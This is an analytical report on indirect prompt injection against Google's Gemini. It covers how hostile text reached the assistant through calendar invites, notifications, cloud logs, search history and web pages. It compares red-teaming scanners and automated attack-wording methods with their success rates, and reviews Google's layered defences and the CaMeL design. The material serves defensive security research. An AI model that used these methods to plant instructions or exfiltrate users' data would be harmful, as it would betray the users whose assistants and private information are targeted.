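Promptfoo, another open tool, offers two methods. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection Plugin* puts test text into a variable in the application's prompt, and the tester has to name the variable. Promptfoo's example is a travel assistant whose standing instructions include the user's name. The *Indirect Web Pwn Strategy* generates a realistic web page, hides an instruction in it and tells the agent to visit the page. To test for data theft, Promptfoo's server checks for requests to a tracking address, which are much better evidence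 than a phrase in a reply. This second method needs Promptfoo's cloud service and an agent that can fetch web pages.

RAMPART, which Microsoft built on PyRIT and released in May 2026, is the most flexible of the four. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), PyRIT is best suited to security researchers who test a finished system from outside, while RAMPART is for the engineers building it. Microsoft's *XPIA* explains the procedure. The tester writes a "surface", which is code that places text in a data source such as an inbox or a file system. RAMPART plants the text, waits until the product has indexed it, sends a harmless request and checks whether the agent does something forbidden, such as emailing a stranger. It then removes the text.

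| Tool | Where the test text goes | What the tester must supply | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | The prompt itself | Task, surrounding text, planted instruction and expected phrase | The phrase in the reply |
| PyRIT | In the examples, a web page or a CV | Upload location, code that makes the assistant read it, and a scorer | Whatever the scorer detects |
| Promptfoo | A prompt variable or a generated web page | The variable's name, or an agent that can fetch pages | Signs of influence in the reply, or a request to a tracking address |
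| RAMPART | A chat attachment, or any source the tester has written a surface for | The surface, a harmless request and the forbidden action | The forbidden action, or telltale text in the reply |

RAMPART can plant text in several places at once and send several requests in sequence. Someone who had written a calendar surface for it could therefore reproduce even the calendar attacks that needed two invitations or a second message from the user, but they would first have to think of testing the calendar. The researchers could not have used RAMPART, because it came out after Google had fixed all the Gemini flaws.

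### The argument for studying the product

The case for saying that these flaws took a study of Gemini has four premises:

1. A scanner tests only the inputs it can write to.
2. In these attacks, the text entered a store outside the assistant's interface, and it came from somebody other than the user.
3. The interface doesn't show which stores the assistant reads.
4. Knowing the store isn't enough, because the right field, length, wording and trigger differ from product to product.

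If all four are true, somebody had to map each path through the product before a tool could test it.

### Writing to the right place

A scanner tests only what it can write to, which depends on who sets it up. Some companies let their web agents visit only approved sites, where a tester usually can't publish anything. For these cases, *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the web and can alter pages on the way. A tester can use it to find out how the agent reacts to hostile text without first finding a way to publish that text.

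Outsiders could not have done this with Gemini's calendar, because Gemini fetches the events inside Google's own systems. But they could have used a script with a second Google account to send real invitations. It is even easier for a script to send a web request with an odd User-Agent header. The attack tool that Pasquini and colleagues built for server logs automatically searches a website for places to write. Automated tools can therefore reach stores outside the assistant's interface, although the stock examples don't.

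Search history is a harder case, and it doesn't quite fit the second premise. An outsider chose the search terms, but Google received them as the victim's own searches. A tool could repeat Tenable's browser trick, but only after somebody had invented it.

The argument is weakest for Tenable's Browsing Tool flaw, which a scanner that plants instructions in web pages had a reasonable chance of finding. Gemini could send a user's saved information to an outside server while fetching a web page. Promptfoo's web strategy tests for much the same thing by planting an instruction in a page and checking whether private data arrives at a tracking address. Somebody would still have had to connect the scanner to the Gemini app and find wording that worked, and Tenable's own first attempt failed.

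### What the interface shows

The claim that the interface hides what the assistant reads is the weakest of the four. It is true of some paths and plainly false of others. A path also has two parts: the assistant has to read the store, and an outsider has to be able to write to it. The part that was hard to see was different in each of the Gemini attacks.

| Path | Could a tester know that Gemini read it? | Could a tester know that outsiders could write to it? |
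|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Yes, Google presents Calendar as one of Gemini's connected apps | Yes, Google's help page explains who can add invitations |
| Notifications | Yes, reading them aloud is a feature | Yes, anyone with a phone knows |
| Cloud logs | Partly, since a button offered to explain an entry but didn't show which parts Gemini would read | Yes, for anyone who knew about log injection |
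| Search history | Yes, Google announced it | No, Tenable had to find a way |

A tester who went through Gemini's connected apps and checked who could write to each would have identified the calendar as a possible way in within the first hour. The calendar study was valuable because it showed that the attacks worked and how far they reached. Tenable's two entry points, cloud logs and search history, took more work to find.

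Some scanners also do a little reconnaissance by asking the product about itself. Promptfoo's *Target Discovery* describes an agent that questions the target until it has a profile of the target's purpose, limits, tools and users. *Tool Discovery*, from the security company Mindgard, describes a similar command with an option to send another 100 to 150 requests to try to get past the product's guardrails.

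These questions would probably have revealed the calendar, since a model needs a description of its tools to use them. But the profile contains only what the model can report, which Promptfoo acknowledges by labeling one of the answers "The target believes its purpose is". A model may not be able to report text that ordinary software adds to its context without a tool call. For example, when an engineer pressed the button in the log viewer, Google's software built a prompt from the log entry, and a model questioned beforehand might have had no information about this step. A model also usually can't determine who is allowed to write to a source. If a tester had asked Gemini who writes a user's search history, it would presumably have answered that the user does.

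*MUZZLE* (2026) more seriously challenges the idea that a person has to do the mapping. The system tests web agents, and its developers believe it is the first to do so from start to finish without human help. It automates reconnaissance by following the steps an agent takes during a task, then picking out and ranking the page elements where planted text might work. It writes text to suit those elements and revises it after seeing what the agent does.

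However, MUZZLE works under favourable conditions. It runs in a sandbox, a closed copy of the web set up for testing, where it can follow the agent's steps. Outsiders who tested Gemini saw only part of what it was doing, such as what appeared in the "Show thinking" display. A sandbox also contains only what its builders put there. If they had not thought to include server logs, MUZZLE could not have found that Cloud Assist reads them.

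These limits may not last. A capable AI agent with a phone, two accounts and a few days could probably do much of the researchers' reconnaissance. Its success would suggest that finding these flaws doesn't require a human researcher, but the agent would still have to study the product.

### Field, length, wording and trigger

The published attacks provide plenty of evidence for the fourth premise. The two calendar attacks used different fields, and Tenable had to fit its text to the format of a log entry in one of its attacks and to a length limit in the other.

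Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, explain why it is hard to guess which field will carry an injection. Tools often return more than the agent needs, and attackers often use the surplus. An agent that wants only an email address may load the whole contact record, including a description and comments. A tester who looked only at the email field would miss an injection in the others. The paper also points out that many fields have a strict format. A date or an email address leaves little room for a paragraph of instructions, so testers can begin with the free-text fields.

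Wording matters a great deal, even when the text is in the right place. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several wordings on GPT-4o in the same simulated applications. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions worked in 5.4% of cases, and labelling the planted task as a to-do item worked in 3.7%. A message written as if it came from the user, asking for the planted task to be done first, worked in 47.7%. At least one of the wordings worked in about 58% of cases. A scanner that uses a single poor stock phrase could therefore plant it in the right field and still report no flaw.

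Machines are best at finding good wording for an injection. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested a method called TAP in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. One language model writes candidate texts, and another scores from 1 to 10 how far the agent complied with each. The software discards candidates that stray from the goal and refines the others. In one case, the user asked who else was invited to a networking event. The calendar entry contained an order falsely attributed to an administrator, and the agent sent an email on the attacker's behalf.

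With GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Against GPT-5 itself, the rate was about 5%, though at least one of four attempts succeeded for 30% of the tasks. Texts tuned on the small models did not work on GPT-5, so a tester has to run the search on the commercial product itself instead of on a free model. For Gemini's calendar, each attempt would mean sending an invitation, asking Gemini a question, checking the result and deleting the event.

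Hofer and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the agent works, including its prompt templates, its tools and the format for calling them. This is standard in security research, because a defence that depends on secrecy is weak. But it means the attacker starts with most of what the Gemini researchers had to find out.

There are two objections to the fourth premise. First, Nassi and colleagues deny that attacks on such assistants require extensive knowledge of the target. They are right about an attacker who already has a working event title, but writing the title requires more knowledge. Second, Microsoft engineers say that an attack on one product will often work on another "with minor variations". Yair's experience supports this, since he adapted the calendar text for notifications with only small changes. But both were surfaces of a single assistant, and he had to know about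 the second before he could adapt the text for it.

Knowledge that a surface exists does carry over easily. Once somebody has published an attack, any tester can add its surface to a list and try it on the next product. After Tenable's report, a sensible list would have included the User-Agent header in server logs, and Tenet later used that header to reach coding agents through Cloudflare's logs. The calendar also worked a second time, when Miggo attacked Gemini through a different field. But a list helps only with products that have the surfaces on it, and one drawn from the Gemini disclosures would not have included the version label of a Docker image.

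### Calendars in a simulated office

Researchers had planted text in simulated calendars before anyone reported the calendar attacks on Gemini. AgentDojo, a testing environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, simulates an office with an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, along with a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace. It has 97 agent tasks, such as summarising a day's appointments. The researchers paired these with attackers' goals, such as stealing a security code, to make 629 test cases. A program then checks the state of the simulated world, such as whether the agent sent an email, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

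The models tested included Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google's assistants still used among other models in early 2025, though not necessarily in the same version. Attacks on it succeeded in 25.6% of cases across the four environments. Anyone who read the benchmark in 2024 could therefore have known, without studying Google's product, that a model of this kind would follow a stranger's instructions in about a quarter of such tests.

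AgentDojo could not have shown the Gemini researchers whether the product was vulnerable, because its setup fixes the answers to questions they had to investigate. Each task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to complete it. The software uses that list to plant the attack text in those tools' output, at points the designers have marked as open to outsiders, so the model is almost certain to read it. AgentDojo doesn't test whether Google Calendar accepts a stranger's event, whether Gemini reads the description or only the title, or what the user has to ask.

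Each AgentDojo test also ends after a single user task. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker could use planted text to tell an agent to wait for a later task, as most of the 2025 calendar attacks did, but their environment did not cover this. AgentDojo also set no limits on the length or format of planted text; the researchers left such limits for future work. They found that text near the end of a tool's output worked best, with success rates of up to 70%, and noted that an attacker might influence the order when a tool sorts its results by date. The sender of a calendar invitation chooses its date and so may have this advantage, but AgentDojo could not test it.

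Google's assistants also had protections that the simulation lacked. For both reasons, the score for attacks in AgentDojo doesn't establish whether a product is vulnerable to them.

### What the vendor's own testers can skip

Google's engineers can look up what Gemini reads, so much of the argument doesn't apply to them. Microsoft recommends that when engineers add a new data source to an agent, they add a safety test for it in the same set of code changes. A team that followed this advice when it connected Gemini to search history would have planted instructions in a test user's past searches. It would not have needed Tenable's browser trick, because Google can write to its own database.

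A scanner might well have shown that Gemini obeyed instructions in old searches. But a team that trusted the search history could reasonably have classified the result as a user attacking their own assistant, because a tool that tests whether the model obeys doesn't check how a stranger could write to that history.

Insiders can also judge the outcome better. A scanner that graded only Gemini's answer would have missed Miggo's attack, because the stolen summary went into a calendar event instead. When Microsoft's RAMPART has access to an agent's replies but not its tool calls, it changes a verdict of "safe" to "undetermined". Outsiders who test a finished product will often have to accept that verdict, but Google runs its own automated attacks on Gemini and can check which tools the model called.

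Even a well-placed test can miss a flaw if it runs too few times. Microsoft's documentation includes an example that runs a test five times and passes the agent if at least 80% of the runs are safe, so one successful attack in five is acceptable. Suppose an attack works 25.6% of the time, the rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro in AgentDojo, and the runs are independent. The chance that the agent passes is then:

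0.744⁵ + 5 × 0.256 × 0.744⁴ ≈ 0.62

The agent would pass more often than not. Such a threshold may suit engineers checking whether a recent fix still works, but someone looking for new flaws should count a single successful attack as a finding.

### An experiment that would settle more of it

The argument so far is based on how the tools work, not on running any of them against the vulnerable versions of Gemini. Google has since fixed those versions, so outsiders can no longer test the tools on them, and a fair test would need new targets.

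Researchers could build 20 assistants, each of which reads a different mix of sources, and leave several paths open in each one. Some paths would run through web pages and documents. Others would run through by-product records such as logs, or through fields that few people think about. The testers would not know which paths were open, and five groups would get the same number of days to find them:

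- a scanner with its standard tests
- a scanner with a list of every surface disclosed so far
- a scanner with the developers' full inventory of what the assistant reads
- human researchers with an ordinary user's access
- an AI agent with the same access as the human researchers

The judges would count a path as found only if text from an outsider's account had reached the model, which they could check with a harmless marker word. They would record separately whether the model obeyed, because a group could find the right field without finding wording that works, or the reverse. They would also record the hours of human work, including writing surfaces and connecting the tools.

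If finding these flaws requires studying the product, the standard scanner should find the paths through web pages and documents but miss most of the others, and the scanner with the full inventory should do about as well as the researchers. The claim would be wrong if the standard scanner matched the researchers on logs and similar records. The scanner with the list of disclosed surfaces could produce the most useful result, because if it found nearly everything, somebody would need to study each new kind of surface only once, and scanners could handle later products. A good result for the AI agent would mean that the product had to be studied but that an AI could do it without people.

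The number of attempts each group would need depends on how often the attack works. If it works 5% of the time, roughly the rate against GPT-5, a tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. At 25.6%, 11 are enough. Testing each of the 144 combinations for the invented assistant described earlier 59 times would take 8,496 attempts, which a scanner could finish in a night but would take a person about a month.

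A smaller version could use real products. Microsoft's *pyrit executor workflow* describes a manual variant of PyRIT's injection test, which pauses while a person triggers the assistant and pastes its reply back in for scoring. This would let testers include assistants that can't be automated. But nobody outside the vendor knows how many paths a real product has open, so the testers could compare the groups' results with each other but not with the actual total.

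The purpose-built version has a weakness too, because whoever chooses the hidden paths can decide the result. Filling the 20 assistants with web pages would favour the scanners, while filling them with obscure logs would favour the researchers. One remedy would be to freeze the scanners' versions and the list of surfaces, then copy the paths from flaws that researchers disclose afterwards.

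## What Google's repairs changed

Google could stop these attacks at three points. It could keep outsiders' text out of the calendar, logs and search history. It could stop Gemini from obeying the text, by training the model or by filtering the text out first. Or it could block the harmful action or the channel used to exfiltrate data.

Closing a route that attackers use to plant text in Gemini's context stops every attack that uses that route, while a trained model or a filter stops only attacks whose wording it detects. Blocking one effect of an attack leaves the planted text in the context, where it can still cause any effect that Google hasn't blocked. The next table sorts the known fixes.

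| Flaw | What Google changed | Point of repair | Can outsiders still write there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar titles (Nassi and colleagues) | Content classifiers, link handling, confirmation of sensitive actions | Obedience and consequence | Yes, if the user's settings allow it |
| Calendar descriptions (Miggo) | New defences that Google hasn't described | Unknown | Yes, if the user's settings allow it |
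| Cloud logs | No clickable links in summaries | Consequence | Yes |
| Search history | Vulnerable model rolled back, further hardening | Probably obedience | Unknown |
| Browsing Tool | Block on sending data out through browsing | Consequence | Not a way in |
| Notifications | Better content classifier | Obedience | Yes |

No published description shows Google closing a write path. For Miggo's attack, Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026) reports only that Google added measures against similar attacks. The search-history fix is also hard to classify, because rolling back a model changes the model that reads the history, but Google may also have changed how it records searches.

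Google had good reasons to leave most of these paths open, since people need invitations and engineers need complete logs. But leaving them open lets an attacker whose text fails send another version to the same place, as Miggo did with the calendar.

### The layers of June 2025

Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* on 13 June 2025, while Nassi and two colleagues were waiting to publish the calendar study. In it, Google thanks all three researchers and describes a model trained on examples of attacks, with five further layers of defense in the product around the model.

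The content classifiers are separate machine-learning models that look for hostile instructions in the material Gemini has fetched. If they find hostile instructions in one of several emails, Gemini answers from the others. If all the material is hostile, Gemini gives no answer. Google was still rolling these classifiers out in June.

Google's "security thought reinforcement" layer surrounds the fetched material with reminders that the model should do what the user asked and ignore any other instructions. The model still reads the hostile text, so this layer works only if the model follows the reminders instead of that text.

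In its answers, Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, and it replaces links that look dangerous with a note saying that it has removed them. It checks links with Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites.

Gemini asks the user to confirm some risky actions. In Google's example, a user tells Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it found before it deletes anything. The last layer is a notice that tells users when a defence has stopped something and links to a help page. It is meant to help them recognise similar attacks later.

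Google gives no success rates for any of these layers. Google reports in its post that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure doesn't measure prompt injection. Nassi and colleagues write that the layers were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests, and don't specify which applied to each layer.

The link handling also didn't cover the web requests that Tenable's Browsing Tool attack relied on. Google confirmed a fix for that flaw five days after the post.

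### How Google tested the model

Google DeepMind had published test results for the model itself a month earlier. Shi and colleagues tested the Flash versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, both since replaced, without the protections that Google adds in its products. The results are therefore out of date, but they are unusually detailed for a company testing its own model.

In the email test, the model had one tool for reading email and another for sending it. The researchers invented a long conversation that included a secret, such as the user's passport number. The user then asked for a summary of the latest email, which contained the planted text. The attack counted as a success only if the model called the sending tool with the attacker's address and the correct secret, rather than just writing out the command as ordinary text.

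The calendar test had the same structure. The attacker shared an event with the user, the user asked about it, and the model had to write the secret into the event's description. Google's researchers had tried this exfiltration channel in the laboratory before Miggo took meeting data out of Gemini in almost the same way.

To find texts that worked in many conversations, the researchers made 2,000 of them for each scenario and kept some back for the final test. Three automated methods wrote the planted text:

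- Actor-Critic uses one model to propose a text and another to suggest improvements, based on how likely the target was to make the harmful call.
- Beam Search starts with a blunt request and adds random tokens to the end, keeping those that make the harmful call more likely.
- TAP, the method that Hofer and colleagues later tested on other models, refines the most promising of several candidates. Shi and colleagues changed how it scores them, because a model asked to grade the failed attempts couldn't rank them reliably. Their version counts how many characters separate the target's output from the call the attacker wants.

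In each scenario, at least one attack method produced a text that worked against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of test conversations. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce. Password reset tokens were harder to steal than passport numbers, probably because they were much longer and the model had to copy them exactly.

The researchers then used these attacks to harden Gemini 2.5. A fourth method rewrote successful texts into thousands of new ones. For each, the researchers generated a response that did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker, then trained the model on these examples. They left the calendar tool out of the training data to see whether the protection would extend to a tool not covered in training. The table shows how often new attacks developed against each model succeeded in stealing a passport number.

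| Test and method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5, after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, meaning percentage points averaged across the six rows. Hardening nearly eliminated the attacks that relied on random tokens, but the best text from TAP, which writes ordinary language, still worked on the calendar almost every time.

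The model's protection extended to the calendar, a tool that wasn't in its training data, but not reliably. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points on email and only 5 on the calendar, as would be expected if the model had learned to protect only the tools it was trained on. But the success of the other two methods fell further on the calendar than on email. Given these mixed results, no one should assume that the protection would hold for notifications or logs without testing them.

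These rates are higher than a real attacker should expect, because the researchers assumed that the model always fetched the planted text, allowed the attacker thousands of attempts to improve it, and reported results only for the best text each method found. However, the test attack was too easy to defend against in one respect, because it sought a single immediate extra tool call, whereas most of the 2025 calendar attacks waited for the user's next message.

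### Attacks adapted to the defence

Gemini 2.5 looked much safer in a less demanding test. Before developing new attacks against it, Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts containing texts they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts worked 18% of the time, compared with 92% on the older model. The researchers say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

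The researchers found a similar problem with defences added around the model. They tried eight of these on Gemini 2.0 in the calendar test, first with attack texts developed against the undefended model and then with texts developed with the defence switched on. These adapted texts did at least as well as the originals in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method. The originals did better in the other eight, so a careful tester needs to try both.

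One of the eight defences was a filter for text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as strings of random tokens. An attacker can avoid such a filter by writing normal sentences. The researchers set it to flag 1% of harmless text by mistake, which would already annoy users, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The simplest defence, a warning after the fetched material telling the model not to reveal the user's private information, was among the most effective. With the warning, adapted TAP attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 10.8% of the time. Attacks on the hardened Gemini 2.5 succeeded 6.2% of the time with the same warning and 94.6% without it. A similar instruction placed before the fetched material helped much less, so the instruction's position seems to matter a great deal.

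The warning would be hard to use in a product because people sometimes want an assistant to share private information, such as a passport number with a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning suits their simple test too well and might fail against an attack with several steps.

### The defences in late 2026

By late 2026, Gemini could browse websites, run code and work through a user's files, and Google had added defences for these abilities. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a user asking why an electricity bill was so high. To answer, Gemini has to read old bills in the user's email, visit the electricity company's website and analyse the figures.

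Classifiers scan the content Gemini fetches before it reaches the part of the system that plans the task. Further checks inside the model look for signs of an injection as the model reads. Fixed rules outside the model then limit which web addresses Gemini may open or send information to. Google says it needs these rules because no detector catches every attempt. These rules cover more than the link handling of June 2025, which Google described only for links and images in Gemini's answers.

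Gemini runs code on an isolated virtual computer, and a component called Policy Guardian checks commands and changes to files before they take effect. Another component, the Action Safety Agent, compares the actions Gemini proposes on websites and in connected apps with the user's original request and the steps so far. If an action could have serious effects, it asks the user for confirmation, even if the user has told Gemini always to allow that tool. When Gemini reaches a login page, it hands the browser over to the user.

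Google says the classifiers scan "search results, web pages, emails, and files". That list leaves out calendar entries, notifications, server logs and a user's search history, which is a record of queries rather than results. But Google also says the scan covers "external content and tool outputs", which could include anything Gemini fetches with a tool.

| Source | In Google's late-2026 account | Other evidence of protection |
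|---|---|---|
| Emails, files and web pages | Named | Google also described classifiers for emails and files in June 2025 |
| Calendar entries | Not named | Google added classifiers and confirmations in response to the calendar study |
| Notifications | Not named | Google confirmed that a better classifier had mitigated Yair's attacks |
| Search history | Not named | Google told Tenable that it was still hardening the feature |
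| Cloud logs | Not named | Cloud Assist no longer displays clickable links in log summaries |

Outsiders can't tell from what Google has published whether its classifiers scan log entries or old searches. A source may be protected even if a blog post omits it. The classifier evidently covered notifications by November 2025, for example, though Google doesn't name them in its later account. Google might also have left Cloud Assist's logs out of an account of Gemini's defences because Cloud Assist is a separate product.

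The same uncertainty applies to Google's testing. Before launch, its testers planted instructions in shared documents, emails and web pages, where the standard scanners also put their test text. Gavish names Gmail and Docs as examples of apps where Google measures its defences. Google measures each improvement by running the same attacks with the defence on and off, but Gavish gives no results.

### Does a general defence make mapping unnecessary?

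Some of these defences don't depend on where the text came from. If Gemini treated every source as equally untrusted and checked every action against the user's request, it might not matter whether an attack arrived through a calendar or a log. In that case, Google could stop looking for unexpected routes of attack and concentrate on the checks.

In Miggo's attack, the user asked about Saturday and Gemini tried to create an event. A check that compared the two could have detected the mismatch without tracing the instruction's source. It is less clear whether Google's current check would stop the attack, because adding an event to the user's own calendar may not count as serious enough to need confirmation.

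The order of the disclosures is evidence against relying on general defences alone. In a statement for the calendar paper dated 26 June 2025, Google said it had deployed classifiers, link handling and confirmations. Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* reports that the attack worked even though Google already had a separate language model to detect malicious prompts. In August, Yair reported that he had bypassed the confirmation check through notifications.

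Miggo published its findings in January 2026 but doesn't say when it ran the test. In the text it planted, Miggo asked for the meetings on Saturday 19 July, a date that fell on a Saturday in 2025. If the researchers chose a date close to the test, they ran it within weeks of Google's statement, perhaps before the classifiers had reached every user. The attack therefore shows that attackers could still use the calendar after the first repairs, but not that the finished defences would have failed. None of the researchers' attacks on Gemini described here tested the defences of late 2026.

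Even a general defence protects only the paths it is connected to. Google's checks on displayed links, for example, did not cover the Browsing Tool. Engineers have to know that Gemini reads log entries before they can attach a classifier to them, and measuring how well the classifier works there requires planting a test injection in a log.

Google's own process also depends on discoveries. According to Gavish, Google catalogues newly found attacks, whether they come from its testers, its automated tools, outside researchers or published reports. It then generates variations of each attack, retrains its detectors on them and adjusts its models' instructions. In urgent cases, it can change a setting or block a specific text pattern without waiting for retraining. Gavish says the automated tools help to map complex attack paths, so people may not have to do all of this work, but he doesn't say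 which sources the tools can write to.

### Keeping instructions and data apart

Most of Google's layers are designed to detect bad instructions or actions. A different approach is to build the assistant so that outside text never reaches the model that decides what to do. Shi and colleagues recommend combining model training with one such design, CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The two papers share four authors.

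CaMeL uses two models. The planning model sees the user's request but none of the fetched material, and it writes a short program for the task. If a user asks whether they are free on Saturday, the program might look up that day's events and report any conflicts. A second model, which has no tools, reads the events and returns only the information the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before using a tool.

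Miggo's planted text would have had no obvious way to succeed against this design. A program written to answer a question about Saturday has no step that creates an event, and the text couldn't add one because the planning model would never have received it. Polite wording wouldn't help the attacker, because this protection doesn't depend on recognising the text as hostile.

CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's simulated tasks under its security guarantees, while an undefended system solved 84%. Some requests are hard to plan without reading the data first. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever the latest email says, the planning model can't determine which steps to include without the email's contents.

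CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, because the second model still reads the hostile text and can return false information. Yair's simplest attack made Gemini announce a message that the victim's manager had never sent. The user had asked Gemini to read out a message, so CaMeL would have had no forbidden action to block.

The security rules again depend on who can write to each source. A cautious designer could distrust everything except the user's typed request, but the assistant would then constantly have to ask for confirmation, even to use an address from the user's own contacts. To reduce these interruptions, the designer would relax the rules for sources that only the user can write to. Before Tenable's report, most designers would probably have counted search history as one of these sources.
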